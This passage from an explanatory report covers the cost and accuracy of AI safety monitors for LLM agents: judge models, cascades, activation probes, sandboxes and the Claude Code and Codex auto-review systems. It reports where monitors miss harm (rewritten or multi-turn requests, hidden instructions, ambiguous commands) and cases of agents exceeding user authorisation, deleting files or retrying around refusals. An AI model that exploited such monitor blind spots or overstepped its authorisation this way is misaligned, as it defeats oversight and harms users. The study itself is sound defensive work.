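Simple code can't settle questions of purpose or context, such as whether a customer's message amounts to consent, so developers often give these questions to a judge model. Each judgement takes about a second or more, so much of the engineering work goes into calling the judge less often or replacing it with something faster.

### Why some rules need a judge

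*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a guard for coding agents that intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a network. Whether a request is acceptable often depends on the user's task, which a fixed rule cannot take into account. For example, editing the command line's startup file is reasonable if the user wants to change where the computer looks for programs, but suspicious if the user only wants a better README file.

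To measure what the judge contributes, Joos and Pradel removed it. The remaining software allowed only what its 60 preset permissions covered. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved 8.2% of its tasks, down from 72.9% with the judge. They also adapted AgentSpec's handwritten rules to the same agent. Those rules let 28.8% of attacks through. They also blocked 25.9% of acceptable tool calls, largely because one rule refused every use of the Python interpreter.

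A judge that reads written rules is also easy to update. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a policy and a piece of content, then return a decision with their reasoning. A developer can revise the policy at any time, whereas a conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and must be retrained for a new policy.

This flexibility can reduce accuracy. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its policy-reading models. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods rank risky entries in an agent's memory. On each of three benchmarks, the best small classifier outperformed two large general-purpose models that had seen only a few examples.

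The wording of the judge's prompt also affects its error rates. In *Agent-Sentry*, a judge with a tuned prompt wrongly blocked 2.0% of harmless runs and missed 4.6% of attacks. With an untuned prompt, the same model blocked 18.0% and missed 24.5%.

### What one judgement costs

AgentBouncer's judge receives general guidelines, the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call, and the request it must judge. It returns "allow" or "deny" with a one-sentence reason. Each judgement takes 3.3 s and costs $0.00048 on average, or about $1 per 2,000 judgements.

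A language model processes its input tokens in parallel but writes its output one token at a time. If a judge reads 3,000 tokens and writes 78, the input accounts for about 97% of the arithmetic, but the output can account for most of the delay. If the two guards timed in Safety Sentry differ only in the length of their verdicts, their timings imply about 19 ms per output token and less than 0.1 s for everything else. A developer who wants a faster judge would therefore do best to shorten its verdict first, since shortening the rulebook mainly saves computation.

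### Calling the judge less often

A single software task in Joos and Pradel's tests involved 28,167 access decisions on average, because even a command that lists files makes many system calls. Sending nearly all of them to the judge would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. AgentBouncer instead handles each request in four steps:

1. It looks for an earlier judgement on the same request in the same run.
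2. It checks the preset permissions, which cover things like running standard system programs.
3. It checks whether the judge has already approved a whole folder or website that contains the requested item.
4. If none of these applies, it calls the judge and stores the answer.

The preset permissions settled 96.69% of the decisions, and the stored judgements settled another 3.28%. The judge decided the remaining 0.03%, or 7.8 requests per task.

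The same study measured AgentSentinel, an earlier system that watches events while a tool runs, has a language model judge them afterwards, and stops the program if the verdict is bad.

| Guard | Judgements per task | Added model cost | Time per task | Tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 60 s | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| AgentBouncer | 7.8 | 38% | 108 s | 72.9% | 10.6% |
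| AgentSentinel | 63.7 | 364% | about 274 s | 76.5% | 33.8% |

The last column covers 340 runs with an attack, and the other columns cover 85 tasks without one. The number of tasks solved differs by only a few across the three rows, so neither guard noticeably hurt the agent's work.

At 3.3 s each, 7.8 judgements take about 26 s, but AgentBouncer added 48 s. The study doesn't break down the other 22 s. Pausing 28,167 system calls to look up a decision would account for it if each pause took 0.8 ms. If so, the lookups together took nearly as long as the judge.

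AgentBouncer's refusals rarely made recovery necessary. It wrongly denied at least one request in 3.4% of acceptable tool calls, but only 0.25% of acceptable calls failed as a result. For example, if a program that lists files isn't allowed to look up the owners' names, it prints their ID numbers instead.

Refusing whole tool calls was far more disruptive. Joos and Pradel also had Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier with 12 billion parameters, judge every tool call. It refused 71.6% of the acceptable calls, and the agent solved 1.2% of its tasks. The classifier cost $0.0087 per task, and the agent's own model costs rose by more than that, from $0.0095 to $0.0202, probably because the agent kept trying to get around the refusals.

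Stored judgements can also let attacks through. In one run, the judge approved a harmless read and extended the approval to an entire system folder. That approval later let through a read that was part of an attack. Stored approvals caused two of the 36 successful attacks.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

AgentBouncer is an example of a cascade, a sequence of checks in which a cheap check sees everything and a costly one sees only what the first can't settle. The average cost per action is

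C = c₁ + *p* · c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and *p* the share of actions that the cheap check passes on. A cascade costs less than using the expensive check alone if c₁ is smaller than (1 − *p*) · c₂.

*Agent-Sentry* has three layers. A small classifier first checks the order of the tool calls and the origin of each argument. If the result is unclear, the software checks whether the argument values come from trusted sources or have appeared in earlier legitimate runs. A judge model decides the cases that are still unclear. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the bill's account number is new to the system. The number and its origin are not enough to determine whether the payment is legitimate, so the judge has to check the number against the user's request and how the file presents it.

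The classifier settled 96.1% of decisions, the list of known values 0.8%, and the judge 3.1%. An average run contained two actions to check, so judging both at 1.2 s each would take 2.4 s. With the cascade, the expected time is 0.031 × 2.4 s, or about 0.07 s, plus less than 0.01 s for the first two layers. With handwritten rules in place of the learned classifier, the judge had to decide 31% of actions, which raises the expected time to about 0.74 s.

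If the escalations are independent, about 94% of runs never reach the judge and finish their checks within 10 ms, while the other 6% wait 1.2 s or more. The 95th-percentile wait is therefore 1.2 s, although the average is only 0.07 s.

*p* also depends on the agent's task. It was 1.0% for a banking agent and 15.0% for a shopping agent, whose legitimate actions often use values from product pages that outsiders can write.

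How errors combine depends on which layers can block an action. In the simplest cascade, the first stage can only escalate, so the software blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the false positive rates of the two stages and *m*₁ and *m*₂ their false negative rates. If their errors are independent, then

false positive rate = *f*₁ · *f*₂

false negative rate = 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂)

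Suppose the first stage flags 10% of acceptable actions and misses 2% of unacceptable ones, while the second flags 1% and misses 5%. If their errors are independent, the cascade blocks only 0.1% of acceptable actions but misses 6.9% of unacceptable ones, more than either stage alone. If the stages tend to make the same mistakes, the cascade blocks more acceptable actions, up to 1%, and misses fewer unacceptable ones, down to 5%.

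The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage flags, so it can't correct the first stage's misses. Developers therefore set the first stage to flag generously. An unnecessary escalation uses some computation and may cause a short wait, whereas an unnecessary refusal forces the agent to recover. When unacceptable actions are rare, *p* is close to *f*₁, so generous flagging also determines how much computation the cascade uses.

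Agent-Sentry's classifier can also block actions by itself, so the formulas don't apply to it directly. The full cascade took about a thirty-third of the time that its judge took alone. It blocked more harmless runs than the judge (3.6% versus 2.0%) but missed fewer attacks (3.2% versus 4.6%). Its error rates were higher on benchmark tasks that differed from its training data, where it blocked 35.6% of harmless runs and missed 9.1% of attacks.

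For the booking assistant, the first-stage monitor can be ordinary code. If it checks all 20 calls at 3 ms each and sends the judge only the two that change a booking, the judge has to decide whether the customer agreed in just those two cases. At 1.2 s per judge call, the checks take 0.06 + 2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.5 s, compared with 24 s if the judge checked all 20. Because the monitor can also block a call by itself, its false positives add to the judge's.

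### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that screen conversations with the company's Claude models, mainly for dangerous information about weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, these classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared that design with three successors. Testers tried to get past each design, and the last column shows the number of serious gaps they found.

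| Design | Relative computation | Share of real traffic flagged for refusal | Serious gaps per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question, which makes it more accurate. It also uses 50% more compute, because a larger model now reads the answers.

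The cascade reduced this cost. Its first stage costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of the traffic. Setting c₂ = 1 gives

C = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433

so the first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433 = 77% of the total. Even a second stage that cost nothing would save only another 23%, so the first stage was the obvious target for further savings.

The cascade accounts for only part of the improvement. The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient second-stage model alone would have reduced computation threefold. The cascade therefore contributed a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts. Rounding in the published figures may explain part of the difference.

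In the final design, the first stage is a probe that uses almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. The formula gives C ≈ 0.055, which is 7.9 times less than 0.433 and matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and 29 times less than the 2025 design. If the 2025 design added 23.7% to computation, the new one should add about 0.8%. Anthropic reports roughly 1%.

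The evidence on errors is weaker than the evidence on compute. The testers found 13 serious gaps in the 2025 design but only two, five and one in the three newer designs, counts so small that the differences among them could be due to chance. The final system's refusal rate is far below the 2025 design's 0.38% but slightly above the rates of the two designs that use more compute. The final system's rate was measured over a month in which it scored real traffic without acting on the results.

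OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computation in some recent launches, which adds up to 19% to the computation used for everything else. The company often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computation for the judge, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first select the content that the reasoning model reviews.

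### How probes work

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations a model has already computed. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*)

Here **x** contains the activations, **w** contains the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

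With *L* layers and *d* activations per layer, the probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or 2·*L*·*d* operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, which comes to about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. At two bytes per weight, the probe's 188,416 weights take up less than 0.4 megabytes, compared with 8 gigabytes for the classifier.

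Training a probe to score every token is difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations. If a conversation turns harmful halfway through, its beginning is still harmless, but ordinary training would teach the probe to score that beginning as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token would not trigger a refusal. When the probe is in use, the software keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number.

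Earlier work at Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. The newer probe performed almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The errors of the probe and this classifier were also less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. For escalated conversations, the final system therefore uses a weighted average of both scores instead of requiring each to exceed a threshold.

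Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, ran a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts to measure the difference between adding a probe and adding a separate guard model that had to finish first.

| Setup | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With the simplest probe | 30 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With the most accurate probe | 40 ms | 7.0 GB |
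| With ToxicChat-T5 (0.8 billion parameters) | 88 ms | 8.0 GB |
| With WildGuard (7 billion) | 100 ms | 21.1 GB |
| With Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123 ms | 22.8 GB |

The model wrote only one token per prompt in this test. With an answer of normal length, the same delays would be a much smaller share of the total time. Only the simpler probes add almost no overhead. The most accurate one has 35 million parameters and added 14 ms.

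That probe detected toxic prompts slightly better than ToxicChat-T5 when both were trained on the same kind of data. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms (100 is perfect), was 84.5, compared with 82.2 for ToxicChat-T5. When the probe was trained on a different dataset, its score fell to 72.9, and the simplest probe's score fell from 73.5 to 53.3. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that probes may fail silently on new kinds of harm, and that a full guard model may still be necessary where threats change quickly.

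### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes they trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to deploy probes with Gemini. A probe uses less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as a language model that reads the same prompt.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Simple linear probe | Selected probe |
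|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Harmful short prompts missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Harmful conversations over several turns missed | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the average when it sits among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe scores every window of ten tokens and uses the highest score. Training on long prompts would also have solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

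The selected probe missed about twice as many harmful multi-turn conversations as the judge. It also missed 42.5% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 20.7% for the judge. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Their cascade allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. The cascade could also outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cascade formula, that cost corresponds to sending only about 2% of prompts to Flash, if those prompts are of average length.

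These studies test whether text is harmful, which is a different problem from checking an agent's tool calls against a company's rules. A probe that detects consent for the booking assistant would need labelled conversations, and probably retraining whenever the airline changed the underlying model. It would also need access to the model's activations, so an airline that rents its model through a commercial service could use a probe only if the provider ran it.

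### Prompt caching, streaming and parallel checks

A judge that reviews every step of a run rereads much of the same text each time. Suppose the airline's rulebook has 3,000 tokens and each of 20 steps adds 300 tokens to the conversation. If the judge starts from scratch at every step, it processes 20 × 3,000 = 60,000 tokens of rules and 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 63,000 tokens of conversation, or 123,000 in total. With prompt caching, the server keeps its intermediate results for text it has already processed, so the judge processes each part only once. The total falls to 9,000 tokens, plus the short instructions and verdicts.

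Caching works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so the rulebook should come first, then the conversation, and the call to be judged last. The cached results take up memory while the run continues.

Streaming means checking an answer while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's exchange classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with everything before it, and Cunningham and colleagues note that prompt caching makes this practical. The software can stop the answer as soon as the score is too high, but the user may already have read the beginning. Tool calls avoid this problem because a half-written call has no effect. The software can check the call as the model writes it and hold it until the final verdict, which a probe can give almost as soon as the model writes the last token.

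A check can also run in parallel with the agent's work. The wait is then the longer of the two times instead of their sum, but the total computation stays the same. OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning judge this way so that it can answer users quickly and still intervene later.

This is risky when an action takes effect immediately. In 24 of the 340 attacks in Joos and Pradel's study, AgentSentinel stopped the program only after the full damage had occurred. In another 37, part of the damage had already happened.

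The booking assistant could check lookups in parallel and wait for the judge only on calls that change data. If five of its 20 calls change data, the customer waits 5 × 1.2 = 6 s for the judge instead of 24 s. Each of the other 15 checks finishes within the 3.75 s that the agent needs for its next step. However, a lookup can expose another customer's details, so the software would have to hold back any message or further call based on the result until the verdict arrives. If the judge refuses the lookup, the agent has to discard its next step and start again from the refusal.

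## Permission checks in coding assistants

Coding assistants already treat lookups and risky changes differently. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two bounded assistants in daily use, are LLM agents that read and edit a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Their software lets the agent take some actions without permission and controls the others in four ways, often in combination.

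| Method | Delay | Upkeep | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Until the user answers | No setup, but constant attention | Whatever a tired user approves |
| Sandbox | Milliseconds to seconds | New settings for each new tool or address | Harm inside the permitted area |
| Allow-list | Almost none | Someone has to add and prune entries | Anything an entry covers, whatever its effect |
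| Automated review | At least one model call per reviewed action | A description of what the user trusts | Actions that the model misjudges |

### Asking the user

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it edited a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue, the tendency of people who see many permission prompts to stop reading them, appeared within weeks. Users approved about 93% of the prompts. That share had reached 97% by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

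Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for single actions. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, since most requests are routine.

Many users avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves certain shell commands. Many of these rules cover every command that starts a Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports similar Python rules among a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI. A strict check that users bypass can therefore protect less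 than a milder one they leave on.

Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They supervise the run as a whole instead of each step. This supervision becomes harder as commands get longer and one person runs several agents at once.

### Sandboxes and allow-lists

A sandbox limits what a program can access, whatever the agent is trying to do. In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system lets the agent's commands read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks the network by default. The agent rarely needs to ask for permission within these limits, and Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

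The delay depends on the type of sandbox. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a lightweight Linux sandbox designed to start in under 10 ms. Containers, which give a program its own view of the file system, and virtual machines, which simulate a whole computer, can take a long time to set up compared with a command that runs for only 50 ms.

Even a heavy sandbox may add little to the total time a task takes. *Airlock* (2026) compares a stricter sandbox with an existing one. The stricter sandbox raised local processing time by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 s per task, but total task time rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 s, because model calls accounted for most of it. These figures measure only the time added by the extra isolation, since the baseline already had a sandbox.

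Some sandboxes also save a snapshot before each command so that they can undo it. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), copying a 250 MB project before installing a software package raised the total time by 39%, from 4.69 to 6.51 s. Saving only the changes is faster. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured about 0.5 s for each command that their system allowed and 1.5 s for each one that it blocked and undid. Undoing a command restores the files but can't recall data that has already left the computer.

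Sandboxes can also stop the agent from doing legitimate work. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that, of five sandboxes for coding agents, two passed 19 of 23 tests of what a programmer might need, and the other three passed 12. Someone has to adjust the settings whenever the agent needs a new capability, and a sandbox failure can stop the agent from working at all. When Anthropic ran all of Cowork, its assistant for general office work, in a virtual machine, any failure at startup made the product unusable. The company then moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

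An allow-list names the commands or network addresses that the agent may use without asking. Looking up an entry takes almost no time. A rule-based checker in Wu and colleagues' tests made 95% of its decisions in 0.01 s or less. But people have to maintain the list. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineering manager at Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, who found it tedious to curate approved commands by hand.

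An entry can also permit more than its author intended. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that data could leave Cowork through an approved address. Anthropic now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at the listed address. OpenAI, the maker of Codex, recommends in its *Auto-review* documentation using entries for precise commands, such as running a project's tests, rather than entries for a whole programming language.

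### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most prompts with decisions by a judge model that the company calls the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run immediately, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
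2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. It first answers with a single token that means "block" or "allow", under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the answer is "block", the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
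5. If the second decision is also "block", the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer approach.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, edits to a few protected files, such as the assistant's own configuration, also go to the classifier.

The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so prompt caching covers nearly all of the second. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent's justifications from influencing the classifier and keeps hostile text on web pages out of its input. Including the explanations and tool results also made the classifier less accurate in Anthropic's tests. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

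Anthropic has not published how long each permission check takes in Claude Code's auto mode. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned only that the mode might slightly affect token use, cost and delay. In Wu and colleagues' tests, three other model-based guards had median times of 0.31, 0.64 and 3.89 s, depending on the model and hardware.

Checking an agent's actions can cost more than running the agent. In the same tests, a cheap agent model cost $0.0053 per task, while the reviewer in Wu and colleagues' own system cost $0.0135. Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for Claude Code's classifier in August 2026, and *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a guide to the feature, dates the same change for business and cloud customers to September.

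### Fewer wrongful blocks and more misses

Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show how the second check changes the two error rates. An action is overeager if the agent is trying to help but exceeds what the user authorised.

| Error and test set | First look only | Both looks |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
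| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of every 1,000 acceptable actions reviewed, the first look alone would wrongly block 85, while both looks together block four. If each recovery takes 15 seconds, as assumed for the booking assistant, the agent would spend about 21 minutes recovering with the first look alone and one minute with both.

Suppose one in 1,000 reviewed actions is overeager. Over 10,000 actions, the second look would prevent about 810 wrongful blocks and let through one more overeager action. That is worthwhile if the extra action deletes a scratch file, but probably not if it deletes a customer database.

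The 17% estimate is imprecise because it represents about nine of 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

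After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode stops relying on it alone and asks the user. If every action were acceptable and errors were independent, the classifier's first stage alone would reach 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed actions on average. Adding the second stage would raise this to about 5,000 and cut the chance of wrongly blocking three given actions in a row from about one in 1,600 to one in 16 million. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a blocked agent often tries something similar next, so three consecutive blocks will be more common than calculated here.

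The limits work differently when no user is present. In March, Claude Code ended the session when either limit was reached. By September, it instead refused the action and let the agent continue.

### The comparison with human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans. Its main evidence was a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run.

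The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 89.6% of the commands, only slightly more than the classifier alone.

Testers also got worse over the course of a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

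The study is strong evidence that people who approve prompts all day miss obvious dangers. It is weaker evidence about programmers who are responsible for the code they work on, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas in real use, whether an action is overeager often depends on what the user meant. Anthropic published no false positive rate for either side in this study, so the comparison covers missed dangers but not false alarms.

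Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work, so manual sessions may contain more opportunities for serious harm. For example, one engineer in Vorwerck's article leaves auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure.

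The productivity figures have a similar weakness. Among business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review), but this may be because auto mode makes people more productive or because productive people adopt it sooner. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, a more direct effect of removing prompts.

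At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions included a refusal. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but wrongful blocks alone could explain that share. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier reviews 26 acceptable actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. Many users of these apps can't judge a shell command, so asking them for approval may protect them even less than it protects programmers. However, the August figures cover only Claude Code and don't show how well the classifier judges actions such as sending an email.

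### Tests by outside researchers

Independent tests found far higher error rates on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that left the scope or risk of the work unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier does not review. Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier let through 70.3% of the unacceptable ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

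Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. But they show how much the delay depends on the type of work. At a false positive rate of 31.9%, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 63 acceptable actions had been reviewed, instead of 5,000.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on tasks where the danger was often in a program that the agent's command started. The same build command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, so a reviewer that sees only the command can't tell whether it is safe. With auto mode, 62.7% of runs ended in harm on the 102 tasks that hid the danger this way, compared with 14.8% on a broader set of 682 tasks. The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so these results reflect the design of auto mode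 more than the product Anthropic sells.

Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox without network access. It then gives a judge model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed. If the judge refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the first set and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the second.

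The effects report reduced both kinds of error. In a separate version of the test outside Claude Code, Caper's judge blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks without the report, and 17.6% of dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the report, these rates fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. The judge took about 3.2 s in both cases, so the main extra delay was the half second for the sandbox.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, wrote synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, running each one ten times. None succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the test provides little evidence of what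 auto mode adds. Repeated runs of one attack are also not independent tests, and even if the 72 attacks are independent of each other, the true success rate could still be about 4%.

The software developer Willison (2026) responded to these results by asking for more independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later that month a security researcher published an attack that worked in three or four out of five runs, depending on the version.

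### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, relies more on the sandbox. Codex can work freely inside it, and a second Codex agent reviews only requests to go outside it, such as to use the network or write to another folder. The reviewer receives a condensed record of the session that includes tool results, which auto mode withholds from its classifier. It can also look up missing facts, but it doesn't have access to the main agent's hidden reasoning.

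Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. Tired users may have approved some requests that deserved a refusal, so the other 0.9% is not an accurate false positive rate. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager behaviour. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of real cases, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the companies used different tests. In Trajectory Labs' test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and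 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

Auto-review can't prevent harm inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it offers no firm guarantee outside it either. *Running codex safely* reports that OpenAI, in its own work, adds a list of permitted network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Willison quotes an OpenAI statement that GPT-5.6 mistakenly deleted some users' files in July 2026, most often when it had full access and neither a sandbox nor Auto-review. We can't calculate how much either protection reduced the risk without knowing how many people worked in each mode.

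Codex also interrupts the agent after repeated refusals, either three in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. Old refusals drop out of this count, whereas in Claude Code occasional mistakes add up over a long session until they reach 20. At a refusal rate of 0.9%, 50 reviews contain fewer than one refusal on average, so scattered errors alone are unlikely to trigger the Codex limit, even when the agent works for many hours.

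## What blocked actions do to task completion

Claude Code and Codex limit repeated refusals because an agent can get stuck after a block, even a correct one. For example, when a block stops an agent from changing a customer's booking in a way that breaks the rules, the customer still wants the booking changed. The agent has to find a permitted way to do it or recognise that there is none.

### The block-and-revise loop

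Most guards for LLM agents use a block-and-revise loop. When the guard blocks an action, the agent reads the guard's message and proposes another, until one passes or the software reaches a limit on attempts.

Sah and colleagues give an example in which blocking an action works. A customer wants a full refund for a basic economy ticket and says he booked it ten hours ago. The database shows an older booking without insurance, so the rules forbid the refund. The agent plans the refund anyway, and the guard rejects it. The agent explains the rule, keeps refusing when the customer insists, and transfers him to a human. The run counts as a success on the benchmark because the booking should stay unchanged.

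Other runs fail even when the block is correct. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) describe an airline task in which the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Sometimes an earlier step has already made it impossible to finish the task within the rules. The retail rules that Yu and colleagues tested allow one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer correct the address.

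Dantas and colleagues suggest another reason, which no study in their survey has tested. Conversations that contain a refusal may be rare in a model's training data, so the model makes more mistakes after a refusal, and each mistake makes the situation less familiar. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of remaining steps instead of in proportion to it.

### Success, safe success and unsafe success

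Let *R*_i be 1 if run *i* ends in the correct final state and 0 otherwise, and let *V*_i be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule along the way. Over *n* runs,

success rate = Σ *R*_i / *n*

safe success rate = Σ *R*_i(1 − *V*_i) / *n*

unsafe success rate = success rate − safe success rate

Suppose the booking assistant correctly completes 60 of 100 requests but skips the identity check in 15 of those 60. Its success rate is 60%, its safe success rate is 45%, and its unsafe success rate is 15%. These rates do not separate harmful from harmless failures among the other 40 runs, so a failed run that changes a stranger's booking counts the same as one where the assistant only apologizes.

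### The Verifier Tax experiment

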